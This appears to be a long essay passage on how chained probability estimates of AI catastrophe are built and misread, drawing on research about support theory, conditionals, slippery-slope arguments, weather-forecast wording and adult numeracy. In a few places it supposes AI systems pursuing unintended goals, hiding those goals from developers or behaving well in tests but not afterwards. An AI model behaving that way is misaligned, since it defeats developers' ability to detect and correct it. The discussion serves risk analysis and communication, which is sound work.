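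Whether splitting a risk into steps distorts the estimate depends on how much we can learn from one failure about the next, which an outsider can't judge by checking the multiplication. Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70% chance of producing safe systems and, if it fails, gives better methods a 70% chance too. The second figure might be right, because people would be trying harder and would know they had a problem. But if ordinary training failed because the goals of such systems are very hard to shape or even detect, the same difficulty would hinder the better methods and make a clear warning before disaster less likely. Raising the chance of failure at each of the three middle stages by 10 percentage points increases his total from 2.6% to 5.8%.

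### The case for splitting anyway

Yudkowsky advises giving up on this kind of estimate, which he calls "a doomed methodology" and says he has never used, but his argument doesn't support going that far. The product rule is a theorem, so if the conditional probabilities are right, the total for that route is right, however many steps there are. He identifies ways to get these probabilities wrong, and each can be remedied without giving up the steps.

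A forecaster who doesn't split the claim still has to make assumptions about the same steps. To give a 50% chance of disaster, they must think that the systems are likely to be built, that their goals are likely to go wrong and that people are unlikely to stop them, or else have some other route to disaster in mind. Readers can't see these assumptions in a single number, but they could see from Joe Carlsmith's six premises where he and the superforecasters disagreed.

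Bentham's Bulldog points out that people also make the opposite mistake and fail to multiply when an argument needs many things to be true. In the experiments with spinners and marbles, people who had the probabilities of the parts overestimated the probability of the whole. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, because the tasks differ. A listener who hears a speaker's four probabilities and guesses the combined probability will probably guess too high, while one who estimates all four and multiplies them with a calculator may get a result that is too low.

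Carlsmith partly answers this objection in his 2021 report. He used conditional probabilities, added a little for other routes, and got about the same total from three premises as from six. If using more steps had lowered his estimate, the three-premise version should have been higher. This is only weak evidence, though, because he already had his original 5% estimate in mind when he chose the probabilities for the three premises. His later, higher estimate suggests that the original inputs were too low, but it doesn't show that using six steps caused this.

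### The same error in reverse

People who think AI is dangerous often argue that disaster could come about in many ways. This argument can inflate a total just as a long chain can shrink one. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a disaster and each has a 1% chance. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Someone who finds 1% too confident and gives each route 5% instead gets a total of 40%, so reluctance to go near zero now raises the estimate. Failing to update can raise it too. Routes that depend on a shared condition, such as careless developers, tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent exaggerates the chance that at least one succeeds.

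The reply to Bentham's Bulldog gives an example of this as a warning against generic estimates. To survive the next hundred years of superintelligent AI, humanity has to survive each year. A forecaster who knows nothing in particular about any of those years might give each a 99% chance of survival, which implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Because survival requires getting through every year, splitting the period into more steps makes survival look less likely. Any chain of steps required for one outcome is also a list of ways to reach the opposite outcome, so a reader who is suspicious of long chains should be equally suspicious of long lists of dangers.

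### When each step's probability is itself uncertain

One entrant in an essay contest on AI risk, run by the philanthropic Future Fund, argued that estimates like Carlsmith's make the danger look too large. The entrant used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain, assuming that advanced AI arrives. He then simulated 5,000 chains by picking one person's answer at random for each step. Ordinary multiplication of the survey figures gave about 19%, but roughly half of the simulated chains came out below 3%, and about 5% came out at 50% or more. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high results, was 1.6%. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

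A smaller calculation shows how this happens. Suppose each step of the invented chain is equally likely to be 20 points above or 20 points below its stated value, so that the first is either 100% or 60%, the second 80% or 40%, and so on. Of the 16 possible combinations, ten give a total below the average of 9.6%, and the median is about 7%. The total is large only when the figures are high at nearly every step, because one low figure can make the product small. A few totals are far above the average, and the highest is 33.6%.

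But the average of the 16 totals is still exactly 9.6%, so someone who doesn't know which combination is true should give disaster a probability of 9.6%. Similarly, if a coin toss decides whether someone faces no risk or a 20% risk, their risk before the toss is 10%. The contest entry reports that the simple average of its simulated risks stayed close to the Future Fund's estimate of 15%. Its claim that we probably live in a low-risk world can therefore be true even if the probability of disaster is no lower than people had thought. The spread still helps in deciding what to study. The entry suggests finding out whether people could contain a misbehaving system, because the answer would reveal a lot about whether the risk is high or low.

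The random draws also assume that each step's value is independent of the others. If the steps in the small example were all high or all low together, the overall probability would be either 33.6% or 1.4%, and the average would rise to 17.5%. As with the candidate of unknown strength, shared uncertainty makes the overall probability higher than the product of the steps' averages, so a forecaster who ignores it will underestimate the risk.

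### What experiments on splitting have found

In a theory that Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler presented in *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support in a person's mind, written s, and the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People tend to judge an event more likely when its description is split into parts, because the parts remind them of possibilities that the general phrase did not. For example, they give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two are the same. Splitting the description of the alternative makes the event itself seem less likely.

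Listeners might reasonably take a longer description as a hint that the speaker considers the event important. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the person's own telephone number. People had no reason to take that digit as a hint, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Doctors judging a hypothetical emergency patient also gave higher probabilities to the more detailed descriptions.

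People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed some participants a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Other participants saw a shorter version with three of the named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many out of 100 failures belonged to each branch. In the shorter version, "all other problems" should have absorbed the failures from the missing branches. The results below come from the retelling by Slovic and colleagues.

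| Who saw a shorter diagram | "Other" in the full diagram | What "other" should have become | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, but they still overlooked more than half of what was missing. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because when the same branches were missing, the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "other" and the students moved only about 16%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern from a later experiment, in which people who knew more about the subject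 were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

In a second study, people who saw a shorter diagram also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. Even when nothing was missing from the diagram, people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it was shown as two branches instead of one. Adding detail within a branch made little difference, so the effect seems to come from the number of branches. The experiments compared groups of participants with each other, not with records of real breakdowns, so they show that the diagram affects people's answers but not which diagram gives the most accurate ones.

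These results apply most directly to lists of routes to disaster, because branches are alternative causes, whereas the steps of a chain must all happen. They suggest that an audience will think disaster more likely if a speaker names four routes to it than if the speaker names one and adds "or in some other way". That could happen even if the speaker is trying to reassure them. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends a nuclear waste site by explaining how improbable each kind of leak is, but whose audience had never realised that so many things could go wrong.

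The results apply to chains less directly, through the ways a chain can break. Each of Bentham's Bulldog's five stages describes something that might save humanity, so a reader sees five ways to escape disaster listed separately, but only one disaster. If support theory applies here, that layout should make disaster seem less likely than a plain question about it would, even before anyone multiplies the probabilities.

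### What the speaker chooses

The last step of the invented chain, "nobody stops them in time", has a probability of 40%. A speaker could expand it by listing ways people might succeed, such as developers noticing the problem during testing, a government ordering a shutdown, or other AI systems raising the alarm. Another speaker who also accepts the 40% figure could list ways they might fail, such as systems hiding their goals or companies ignoring warnings because a competitor is close behind. Both lists could be accurate, and the two audiences would probably still form different impressions of the risk.

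Leaving the step whole is also a choice, since it hides both sets of possibilities, and so is presenting only one chain. A listener who sees four steps towards an AI takeover, and nothing about people misusing AI, will probably underestimate the chance of misuse, as the students underestimated the chance of a fault in the parts of the car left out.

The speaker's own estimate may also depend on how the risk is divided into steps. Slovic and colleagues warn that people can distort their own perceptions through "casual decisions they make about how to organize their knowledge". A speaker who has only thought about the danger as four steps can test for this by estimating it again with two steps or eight, preferably before looking up the earlier total. If the estimates differ widely, the 9.6% depends partly on the choice of four steps.

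## What do people hear in place of the claim that was made?

A listener can do the arithmetic correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion by starting from a different claim. One person may hear "if companies build such systems, there is a one-in-ten chance that we lose control of them" and remember a prediction that AI will take over. Another may remember a forecast that a tenth of humanity will die.

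Chained claims are especially easy to misread in four ways. Listeners overlook the condition, guess what the percentage is a percentage of, mistake the probability for the size of the outcome, or reverse the conditional. The experiments below tested for these mistakes using packs of cards, weather forecasts, elections and medical tests, but not forecasts about AI. We can reasonably expect the same mistakes with AI claims, but these experiments don't show how common they would be.

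### The condition drops out

Suppose a speaker says, "If companies build AI systems that outperform people at most work, we will probably lose control of them." A listener later tells a friend that, according to an expert, we will lose control of AI, dropping both the "if" and the "probably." If the speaker gives companies a 50% chance of building the systems and a 60% chance of losing control if they do, the probability that both happen is 30%. The speaker thinks this disaster probably won't happen, but the friend has been told that it will.

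A listener who is certain that companies will build the systems can drop the "if" without changing the probability of the outcome. But the unconditional claim is then the listener's own forecast, which the speaker may not share.

People might fail to understand the "if", or understand it and leave it out later. Psychologists have studied how people understand it by asking them how probable an "if" statement is. Suppose a pack has six red cards and four yellow ones, and three of the yellow cards have a circle on them. How probable is it that if a card is yellow, it has a circle? Most theorists would answer 75%, because only the yellow cards count. In 2003, Jonathan Evans, Simon Handley and David Over, and separately Klaus Oberauer and Oliver Wilhelm, ran experiments of this kind and found that people most often gave this conditional probability. A sizeable minority instead gave the share of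 the whole pack that was both yellow and circled, which here is 30%. These people remember the condition but treat it as part of the outcome. They would take the speaker's 60% as the chance that companies build the systems and also lose control of them, which is twice the chance the speaker has in mind.

Arguments about public policy provide similar evidence. Haigh, Wood and Stewart (2016), in *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, gave 45 psychology students 24 short arguments, such as the claim that legalising voluntary euthanasia will lead to legal involuntary euthanasia. On average, the students gave the bad outcome an 18% chance overall and a 25% chance if the proposal went ahead. They distinguished between the two questions and clearly didn't take "will" at face value. However, they saw both questions together, directly below the argument, which would have made the difference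 hard to miss, while someone who hears a claim once on the radio gets no such prompt.

Most people therefore seem to understand an "if" while the sentence is in front of them, so the condition is probably lost more often in retelling. There is little direct evidence for this. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005), an Italian meteorologist says that journalists who receive percentages turn them into "it will rain or it will not rain". That is one person's account, and it concerns a lost probability, not a lost condition. But anyone who has to shorten a warning will be tempted to keep the outcome and cut the qualifications. Reporters must have felt that temptation when they retold a 10% estimate in September 2026.

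### A percentage of what?

"There is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050" leaves out what the 10% is a percentage of, which statisticians call the reference class. When the number expresses the speaker's degree of belief, the reference class is all the claims the speaker considers 10% likely. A listener might instead think that a tenth of people will die, that a tenth of AI systems will go wrong, or that a tenth of experts expect a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a tenth of people will die has mistaken a possible disaster for a certain one of limited size.

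Gigerenzer and colleagues found this kind of confusion about a much more familiar forecast. In autumn 2002 they asked 750 people in five cities which of three things "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only between a fifth and a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most popular answer in those four cities was rain for 30% of the time, and people there most often picked the correct answer as the least appropriate of the three.

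In their own explanations of a 30% chance of rain, several people thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. A young woman in Athens said, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." Her version suits AI risk better than the official one because it doesn't require counting similar days.

Years of hearing rain probabilities didn't help people understand them much better. Dutch forecasts had included probabilities since 1975, but most people surveyed in Amsterdam still misread them. Across the whole survey, people who had lived with these forecasts for more of their lives did only slightly better. Official explanations may have added to the confusion. The Dutch weather institute's website translated a 10–30% chance of rain as "almost nowhere", which describes the area that gets rain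 rather than the chance of it.

The survey may exaggerate the confusion, because it offered people two wrong answers that they might never have thought of. When Allan Murphy and colleagues asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, a similar question in a 1980 study, only 3% chose the answer about time and 3% the one about area, though the other answers were longer and more carefully worded. In the 2002 survey, many of those asked to explain in their own words just repeated that there was a three in ten chance. The misreading also barely affected what people said they would do. On average, those who chose the correct answer said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for those who chose the answer about time and 51% for the one about area.

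Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac, an antidepressant. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one. Many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. Neither he nor they noticed the misunderstanding, because the sentence seemed clear to both. Patients seemed less anxious once he told them how many people out of ten would have a problem.

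The two readings of a 10% risk from AI call for different responses. If a disaster were certain to kill a tenth of humanity, it would make sense to prepare for it and try to save people. A one-in-ten chance that everyone permanently loses power is mainly a reason to prevent it, since nobody could repair the damage afterwards. Gigerenzer and colleagues advise forecasters to always state the reference class. A speaker on AI can at least say that the 10% isn't a share of people, systems or experts.

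### Probability taken for size

A listener who hears "there is a 5% chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI" may conclude that the danger is minor. Another who hears "there is a 90% chance that AI systems cause serious accidents" may imagine enormous accidents. Each percentage measures only how likely the outcome is, but listeners usually also want to know how bad it would be. If the speaker gives only one number, listeners may use it to judge both.

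Elections are a good place to test this, because a candidate's chance of winning and share of the vote are both percentages, and a small lead in the vote can make a candidate a strong favourite. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, some the chance of winning, and some both. Everyone then estimated both numbers. The forecasts in the table describe the same race.

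| What people saw | Mean estimate of the vote share | Mean estimate of the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected something like a landslide, but they also put the candidate's chance of winning much lower than 87%. Both errors make sense if people confuse vote share with the chance of winning. Of all participants, 38% gave the same number for both.

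A smaller group confused the chance of winning with the vote share. Among people who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within about one percentage point of it. Such confusion can't explain most of the 8-point gap in the table. If 8.6% of those who saw the 87% had also given 87% as the vote share, they would have raised the mean by less than 3 points. The others must have shifted their estimates part of the way toward 87%. Some of them may have been reasoning sensibly, since they hadn't been shown a vote share and an 87% chance of winning is compatible with a big lead if the polls are unreliable.

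When people saw both the chance of winning and the vote share, only 2.1% mistook the first for the second. It might therefore help for speakers on AI to state the size of the outcome next to its probability. This confusion should be rarer with AI anyway, because "humanity permanently loses power" isn't a percentage. People are more likely to make the milder mistake of thinking the outcome itself is less serious because its probability is low.

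A probability can also change what people do even when they read it correctly. In a second study, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play a game in which they could pay $1 to vote for their team and would win or lose $2 depending on the result. Voting fell by about 3 percentage points for every 20 points the forecast chance of winning moved away from 50%. The projected vote share made no detectable difference. The pattern held after the researchers removed people who had misremembered the numbers. A lopsided forecast apparently made the result look settled. A very high or very low probability of AI disaster might likewise discourage people from acting, but that is a guess based on a game with small stakes.

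### The conditional turned round

In the invented four-step chain, every disaster begins with developers building highly capable AI systems. A speaker who says so is making a statement about P(X given Z), the chance that such systems exist if the disaster happens, which is 100%. A listener may take it as a statement about P(Z given X), the chance of disaster if such systems exist. In the same chain that is only 12%. The two are related by

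P(X given Z) = P(Z given X) × P(X) / P(Z)

With the chain's numbers, the probability of the disaster if the systems exist is 12%, while the probability that the systems exist if the disaster happens is 12% × 80% / 9.6% = 100%. These two conditional probabilities are equal only if the systems and the disaster are equally likely overall, or can never occur together. Here the systems are much more likely (80%) than the disaster (9.6%), so confusing the two conditional probabilities makes the danger look about eight times as great.

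The mistake is easy to make because both statements connect the same two events in nearly the same words. The way people describe disasters probably encourages it. Someone explaining how AI might take over often starts with the takeover and works backwards through what must have happened first. Every step then looks inevitable because the speaker has already assumed the takeover.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Clinical Medicine* (1982), the physician David Eddy described a woman who had a 1% chance of breast cancer before her X-ray came back positive. The X-ray detects about 80% of cancers but is also positive for about 10% of women without cancer. Her chance of having cancer is only about 7 or 8%, because so many more women are healthy that most positive results are false. Eddy reported that about 95 of 100 doctors put it at around 75%. The survey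 was informal, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show which mistake someone made. But Eddy also reported that the doctors usually said they had assumed the chance of cancer given a positive X-ray was about the same as the chance of a positive X-ray given cancer.

The same problem could arise with safety tests for AI. Suppose 1% of systems have dangerous hidden goals, and 80% of those systems fail a test, as do 10% of the harmless ones. "Most dangerous systems fail this test" is then true, but "most systems that fail this test are dangerous" is false, because more than nine in ten of the systems that fail are harmless.

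### Why a chained warning sounds like a slippery slope

People who make a slippery-slope argument oppose a small, apparently harmless step because they say it will lead to something much worse. For example, they might say a dieter shouldn't eat one biscuit today because he will want ten tomorrow and soon regain all the weight. Many textbooks on reasoning list this kind of argument as a fallacy. A chained warning about AI has the same structure, since it starts with an acceptable step and moves through several others to a terrible end. A listener who has learned to distrust that structure may dismiss the warning without looking at the steps.

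The claim sounds more like a slippery slope argument when it is retold without its condition and probabilities. The full chain gives a probability for each step, which makes clear that any step might not happen. The retold version is often closer to "if we build this, AI will take over". The philosopher Douglas Walton calls this kind of argument a compressed slippery slope, because it jumps from the first step to the last and leaves out the rest. A listener may be right to reject that version, but it isn't the claim the speaker made.

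In a stricter sense, most of the invented chain isn't a slippery slope. *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) reserves the term for cases where people will come to accept something that they now reject. On this definition, the claim that legal cannabis will make people more willing to legalise cocaine is a slippery-slope argument, while the claim that it will cause more lung disease is an ordinary argument from consequences. When an AI system develops unintended goals, the cause isn't a change in what people accept. The second step fits the definition better, because operators who have given a system a little autonomy without trouble may come to accept giving it a lot.

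Philosophers still disagree about how to judge slippery slope arguments. Stancu (2026), in *Where Do Slippery Slopes Live*, finds little agreement even on what to evaluate. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, argue that arguments of this form can be perfectly good, and that the examples people usually give are weak because their content is implausible, not because of their form.

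### When the argument is reasonable

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to separate good slopes from bad ones. Let b be the benefit of the first step, c the cost of the bad outcome, p the probability of that outcome if people take the step, and q its probability if they don't. If nothing else is at stake, they should refuse the step when

(p − q) × c > b

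An unlikely outcome can justify opposing a proposal if it is bad enough. The students who read the arguments collected by Haigh and colleagues put the chance of the bad outcome at 25% if the proposal went ahead (p) and near 18% if it didn't (q), though strictly the 18% was for the outcome overall. That difference of 7 percentage points means they should have opposed a proposal if the bad outcome was more than about 14 times as bad as the proposal was good. In the invented AI chain, p is 12% and q is zero, because this disaster can't happen without capable systems. Refusing to build them makes sense if the disaster is more than about eight times as bad as the systems are good.

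The formula shows where people can disagree about AI even if they accept every probability in the chain. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases will assign b a high value. Someone who says "if we don't build it, somebody else will" is making a claim about q. If a rival would build the same systems just as carelessly, one company's refusal doesn't reduce the danger, so the argument against that company's next step fails. That argument may still be a good one for an agreement that covers everyone.

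The formula also has a weakness when outcomes are extreme. If a speaker treats the loss of humanity's future as infinitely bad, even a tiny increase in its probability outweighs any benefit. The same reasoning would forbid many other things, perhaps including refusing to build AI, if AI might prevent some other catastrophe. So a speaker can't rely only on the size of the disaster and also has to show that the steps are reasonably likely.

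### What makes a slope convincing

People's judgements follow this account to some extent. Corner and colleagues asked 60 students to rate slippery-slope arguments on topics such as identity cards and euthanasia. They varied how plausible the route to the bad outcome was and how bad the outcome was. Students found an argument more convincing when the route was more plausible or the outcome was worse. The account also predicts that the two should multiply, so that a worse outcome counts for more when it is more likely. The experiment didn't reliably show this. The researchers blamed the small sample and said they had found the effect in later work.

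Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, confirmed the effect of probability and found that a slippery slope argument is also more convincing when its start and end points are similar. An experiment from their 2006 paper shows why this can be sensible: a decision about one case does affect decisions about similar cases. Students read that land in Finland qualified for protection if it had unusually many large animal species, and then judged a place with 179. When the government had just protected a place with 194 species, 11 of 15 students thought the new place qualified too, compared with none of 15 when the protected place had 218. Other students read a warning that protecting the first place would lead to protection for the second, and they found it more convincing when the first place had 194 species.

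Similarity is a poor guide to whether one event physically causes another, since a dropped match doesn't look like the forest fire it starts. An AI warning may begin with a useful program that answers emails and end with the permanent loss of human control. If listeners judge such a chain by how similar its ends are, they will find it weak even if every step is likely.

A slippery slope argument seems more convincing when it includes the intermediate steps. In one of 15 studies in *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025), 500 people rated how logical several arguments were. Half of them read full versions, such as that if Dan spends an extra $5 today, he will spend an extra $20 tomorrow and soon be broke. The others read short versions, such as that if Dan spends the extra $5, he will soon be broke. People rated the full versions as more logical, even though they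 can't be more probable than the short ones. Similarly, Tversky and Kahneman's students judged a flood more likely when the description included an earthquake that caused it. But the participants rating the slope arguments may have been justified, because they were rating logic rather than probability, and an argument that explains how something would happen does give more reasons.

In the same research, which included surveys in the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile, more conservative people rated slippery-slope arguments as somewhat more logical. The average correlation was 0.24, so ideology accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the middle step from the arguments. Anderson and colleagues think that conservatives rely more on intuition and that the middle step makes these arguments intuitively appealing.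 In another of their studies, with 501 people, those who had to think carefully and wait ten seconds before answering gave lower ratings, 4.0 instead of 4.5 on a nine-point scale. The drop looked larger among conservatives, but that difference could have been due to chance.

These surveys don't establish that conservatives will be more receptive to warnings about AI. They mostly used everyday examples about diets, chores and lateness, while a warning about AI also involves people's views on technology companies and regulation. Nearly all the arguments were also bad. In one, an untidy living room eventually leads to the whole house collapsing. We can't tell from these results whether careful thought would raise or lower people's confidence in a chain of plausible steps.

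### What listeners infer about the speaker

Listeners also draw conclusions about what the speaker wants. Haigh and colleagues asked 23 people what they could infer about the attitude of someone who makes a slippery-slope argument. In 77% of the answers, people wrote that the speaker opposed the first step, and in fewer than 1% that the speaker supported it. In the study with 45 students, the worse the outcome an argument predicted, the more strongly the students took the argument to mean that people should reject the proposal.

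Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI. Since that outcome is about as bad as an outcome can be, many listeners would probably hear the estimate as a demand to stop building AI. This is usually a fair inference, but it causes trouble for someone who only wants to give a forecast. A reader could accept the 5% and still want companies to build AI systems.

It causes more trouble for people who warn about AI while helping to build AI systems. In another experiment, Haigh and colleagues told 45 students that the person making the argument either opposed the proposal, supported it or had only recently heard about it. The students found the same argument least persuasive when it came from a supporter. Carlsmith was in a similar position when he joined Anthropic. A person can consistently give such a warning and help to build the systems, for instance because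 they believe others would build them anyway, less carefully. But a listener who hears only the warning can't know that reason, and may decide that the speaker doesn't really believe the warning.

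## How much effort can a speaker expect from the audience?

Many of these misreadings would be rarer if audiences read or listened to the end, kept the "if" when they repeated the claim, and asked what a phrase such as "lose control" means before deciding how likely it is. People who publish a chained claim usually assume their audience will do at least this much. That seems modest, since nobody has to multiply probabilities or know anything about AI, but many listeners don't do it.

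### Why experts expect it

People usually make this effort in ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people who talk to each other follow a cooperative principle. Each tries to say as much as is needed, to say only what they have grounds for, to stay relevant and to be clear. Each also assumes that the other is doing the same, and uses that assumption to work out what the other means. When a researcher tells a colleague that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, the colleague assumes that the figure has conditions and asks about them if they matter. But someone who sees the same sentence in a news feed can't ask the researcher anything, and hasn't agreed to take part in a conversation.

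Experts also overestimate how much of a claim is already clear to their audience. According to Academy 4SC's *Curse of Knowledge*, the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber coined that term in 1989 for the mistaken assumption that others share one's background knowledge. The usual example is a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford. She asked some people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs, which they could hear in their heads, and asked others, who heard only the taps, to name the songs. As *Music Monday can you name that tune most likely not* (2019) retells it, the tappers predicted that listeners would recognise half of the songs, but the listeners recognised only 3 out of 120, or 2.5%.

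Listeners get far more information from an explanation in words than from a tapped rhythm, so speakers on AI are unlikely to misjudge their audience by a factor of 20. Tullis and Feder (2022) call the curse of knowledge pervasive and robust, but add that nobody fully understands how it works. In four experiments, they examined how repeated exposure to trivia questions biases people's estimates of what others know. People base these estimates partly on whether they can answer a question themselves. That cue is useless to someone who has explained AI risk a hundred times, because every step now seems obvious to them.

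Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar ideas a listener must accept before a conclusion makes sense. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that when explanations fail, he usually sees the explainer going back one step when they needed to go back two or more. In his example, a biologist defends evolution by saying that it is the simplest explanation. This persuades a physicist, who has learned to value simple explanations. Someone without that training finds it mildly interesting and wonders why the biologist treats it as decisive. The biologist then concludes that the listener is stupid, while the listener thinks the biologist is arrogant.

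Yudkowsky thinks we evolved to expect that listeners will need only a few steps to follow us, because people in small hunter-gatherer bands shared nearly all their background knowledge. He offers no evidence for this, but his advice doesn't depend on it. He says an argument has to start from something the audience already accepts, and if it skips a step, the audience may decide that the speaker is a crank.

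The third step of the invented AI chain, that the systems pursue unintended goals, contains such a gap. A listener who thinks programmers write out everything an AI system does will reasonably reply that they should stop writing bad instructions. A speaker might go back one step and explain that developers train these systems instead of programming each behaviour. The listener may still suppose that developers can inspect the result and see what goals it has. So before mentioning a probability, the speaker has to go back a second step to explain that developers can't reliably do this, and perhaps a third to explain why a system that behaves well in tests might not behave well later.

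### How people read a plain general statement

Warnings about AI often use sentences such as "AI systems seek power", which leave unclear whether the claim covers all systems, most or a few. Linguists call these generics. Scientists often use them to report findings, and a recent study suggests that the public reads them more broadly than specialists do.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, gave 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees 18 one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine. Each person saw one of three versions of each finding: a generic one (for example, that statins "reduce" the risk of heart trouble), one in the past tense, or one hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". They rated on five-point scales how credible the finding was and how widely it applied, from only the people studied to everyone. The researchers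 also put the questions to two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. The table shows how the postgraduates' and chatbots' ratings of the generic versions differed from those of laypeople.

| Who rated the generic statements | How widely the finding applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 0.32 points lower | 0.22 points lower |
| Biomedical researchers | 0.48 points lower | 0.24 points lower |
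| ChatGPT-5 | 0.25 points higher | 1.05 points higher |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.53 points higher | 0.69 points higher |

Psychologists and biomedical researchers distinguished between generic and past-tense statements more sharply than laypeople did. When a statement changed from generic to past tense, psychologists' ratings of how widely it applied fell by about half a point more than laypeople's. If specialists used generics as shorthand, trusting one another to fill in the limits, they should have rated the two versions about the same. Specialists apparently read generics carefully, even though many use them freely in their own papers. Peters and colleagues suggest that some do so because they wrongly assume the public will read the sentence as cautiously as they would.

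The differences between people are small, less than half a point, and the ratings don't separate how broad a sentence sounds from whether someone believes the finding. But the study may understate the gap between specialists and the general public, because 93% of its laypeople had a bachelor's degree. Scientists from other fields and people with postgraduate degrees in subjects such as the humanities did not differ reliably from laypeople, though there were only about 20 people in each group. If that holds for AI, a speaker should explain as much to doctors or judges as to any other audience.

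The chatbots' ratings matter because people increasingly ask chatbots to summarise research. Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee had already found that chatbots summarising scientific texts often replace qualified claims with generics. Someone who takes the trouble to ask a chatbot about a long report on AI risk may therefore get a version without its conditions. When asked how to word a typical finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the people who chose a wording. Most of those people preferred "this study suggests".

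### Attention

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that persuasion can take two routes. On the central route, people think about the arguments and change their minds if the arguments are good. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues that take little effort to judge, such as whether the speaker is an expert or how many arguments there are. People are more likely to take the central route when they have both a reason and the ability to think about the message. Most people's thinking falls between the two extremes.

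Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had university students listen to a case for making all final-year students pass a new exam. Some heard that the exam might begin the following year, and others that it was ten years away. Students who might have to take it responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the expertise of the source. Many listeners probably see a forecast about 2070 as more like the exam ten years away.

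The model is about persuasion, so it doesn't directly predict whether people will understand a claim, but it suggests that agreement is a poor sign of understanding. A listener may accept a warning because a famous scientist gave it, without being able to say what the scientist thinks would have to happen first. Another may reject it just as quickly because the speaker works for an AI company.

People often share links on social media without opening them. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 that contained links. In about 75% of the shares, the person had not clicked on the link. People did this more often with political content than with neutral content, and more often still when the content matched their own politics. Shyam Sundar told Penn State, his university, that he had assumed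 people read and thought about something before sharing it.

The 75% applies to people who share links, so it can't be used to estimate how many people who see a headline go on to read the article. The data also cover only links that Facebook users in the United States had shared more than 100 times. People don't always share news to inform anyone. In three studies with 4,680 participants in total, *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* found that people were more inclined to share news that suited their side when they thought others on that side would see it. Someone who shares for that reason may never have meant to read the article. Still, anyone who forwards an unopened link about AI risk passes on only the headline and perhaps a line or two of summary, so a condition that first appears in the article is easily lost.

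### Skill

Some people will find a claim hard to follow even if they want to understand it. *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tested adults aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average, 25% of adults scored at Level 1 or below in numeracy. At Level 1, people can handle whole numbers and common percentages when the mathematics is explicit and there is little surrounding text. About 44% reached Level 3 or above, where tasks may have two or more steps and several conditions to satisfy at once. The share of adults at Level 1 or below was 10% in Japan and 56% in Chile.

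The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, a later report on the same survey, counts people who scored at Level 1 or below in either literacy or numeracy. They make up 31% of adults on average, with 24% in England and 37% in the United States. Adults at this level typically struggle to find a single explicitly stated fact in a short text. A sentence with a condition, a date and a percentage is demanding for them, however clearly the speaker writes it.

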